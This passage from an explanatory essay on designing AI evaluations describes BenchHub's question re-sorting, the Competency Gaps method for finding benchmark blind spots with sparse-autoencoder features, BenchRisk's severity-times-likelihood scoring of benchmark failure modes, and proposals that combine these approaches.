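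Existing data is the easiest place to start, and there may be more of it than benchmark names suggest. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 65.1% of BenchHub's English questions fall outside their benchmarks' stated subjects. For instance, one benchmark about using software tools includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball teams. Some of the 65.1% may be mislabelled, since BenchHub's automatic classifier gets the subject right about 87% of the time, but such errors are too rare to explain most of it.

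Searching old benchmarks and sorting their questions differently won't help if nobody has written questions about a subject, or if public data covers only a few well-studied examples, as in LatchBio's virus tasks. Models may also have seen the old questions in training.

The mix of questions can matter as well as the list of subjects. BenchHub repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, and a model's average accuracy in English shifted between methods by a mean of 3.39 points. In a separate example, it chose questions to suit a legal chatbot, and a different model came first. Both results show that the right mix depends on the purpose of the test.

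### Searching inside a model

HARMONY's clustering is one form of automatic search, since it groups questions by how a model responds to them. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes another, called Competency Gaps, which uses the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, which is an additional network, converts this activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. Another language model can label each feature.

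The researchers run a benchmark's questions through the model and measure how strongly each concept is active. They average this activity over the words and word pieces in each question, so that long questions don't count for more. A concept's coverage is its total activity across the benchmark, divided by the average for all concepts. A value of 1 means average coverage, and a value close to zero means the benchmark hardly activates the concept.

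To find the model's weak points, they combine these activities with its scores. If sᵢ is how active a concept is on question i, and mᵢ is the model's score on that question, then

score for the concept = Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Suppose a concept has activities of 3, 1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets only the second one wrong. The concept's score is 3/4, or 75%. The third question has no effect because the concept wasn't active there.

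Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models and more than a dozen benchmarks. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks. 314 concepts were missing entirely from those benchmarks, including regulatory compliance and explaining an AI system's limitations. The model did badly on concepts related to time, palindromes and politely refusing requests. Earlier research had identified some of these as weaknesses of language models.

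The method found that computer security and compilation (converting code into a form that a machine can run) were among the least-covered concepts in SWE-bench. A person can confirm this gap, because none of the 12 projects behind the benchmark is a compiler or a security tool. A developer who relied on SWE-bench to assess cyber abilities would have had a reason to look for other evidence.

Results were fairly stable when the researchers dropped a random 20% of the questions and repeated the analysis 100 times. They also analysed Llama's results using the internal features of another model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar broad themes, though not the same individual concepts. This suggests that outsiders could study a closed model using an open model's features, but they tested this only with small open models.

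The method can't find a gap for a concept that the model doesn't represent at all, such as a rare technique, because that concept won't appear on the list of missing concepts. This matters less for finding narrow strengths, because a model that is good at something probably has some internal representation of it. But a small autoencoder might still merge that representation with a broader one.

Scores also depend on question difficulty, so a concept that happens to appear in hard questions will get a low score even if the model handles it well. Labels can mislead too. "Editing the contrast of images" came up as a weakness of Llama 3.1 8B, which can't process images. The feature with that label had responded to text about photo editing.

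Most concepts are also irrelevant to any particular benchmark. A language model classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's features as relevant, depending on the benchmark. Someone still has to decide which missing concepts matter. The calculation takes little compute once a suitable autoencoder exists, so much of the work is reading and judging the results.

### Ranking what can go wrong

Every way of choosing subdomains leaves something out, so it helps to know which omissions are most serious. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from engineering and information security. It studies 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 precautions.

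Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each kind of failure a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and the risk is

risk = severity × likelihood

A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either the likelihood or the severity of a problem. One problem is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them adjust a model until it does well. This problem has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. Restricting access lowers the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3, which reduces the risk to 0.24.

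One of the listed failures is a task so broad that no reasonable number of questions could cover it. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against this. A benchmark's designers can improve their score by narrowing what they say it measures. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a risk evaluator using a test that is accurately described as covering only viruses still has no results for bacteria.

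McGregor and colleagues score each benchmark on five dimensions and report its lowest score next to its average. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, averages 51 out of 100, which hides a score of only 4 for longevity, or how well a benchmark stays reliable over time.

The numbers come from expert judgement. When five of the researchers separately checked the same benchmark for the 196 precautions, they all agreed on 117. Their statistical agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their estimates of severity and likelihood could be even less certain, because they can't check those against a benchmark's documents.

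Multiplying severity by likelihood can also rank rare but serious problems too low. A failure with a severity of 0.9 and a likelihood of 5% has a risk of 0.045, less than half the 0.1 risk of a failure with a severity of 0.2 and a likelihood of 50%. That ordering is reasonable for many decisions, but BenchRisk's severity score measures how much usefulness a benchmark loses, not how much harm a wrong decision might cause. An evaluator who used the same ranking to choose subdomains could neglect an unlikely gap with very serious consequences.

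### Proposals that combine methods

Most of the published projects use more than one starting point. Both pathway-based projects used existing material and expert judgement, and LABBench2 added experts' suggestions to a ranking by popularity.

BenchHub combines an expert classification with available data and lets users adjust the mix to their purpose. Bohacek and colleagues propose using their automatic search to find neglected concepts, then writing new questions about them. That would address one limit of BenchHub, which can only rearrange existing questions.

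Vowels and colleagues handled rare cases differently. They started from accounts by people who had experienced the relevant problems, then built 48 groups of scenarios from every combination of four risks and three levels of mental clarity. This let them test combinations that would seldom appear in a random sample of conversations. The method works when experts can agree on a short list of features to combine. Ten features that are each present or absent would already produce 1,024 combinations, and the evaluator would again have to choose which ones to test.
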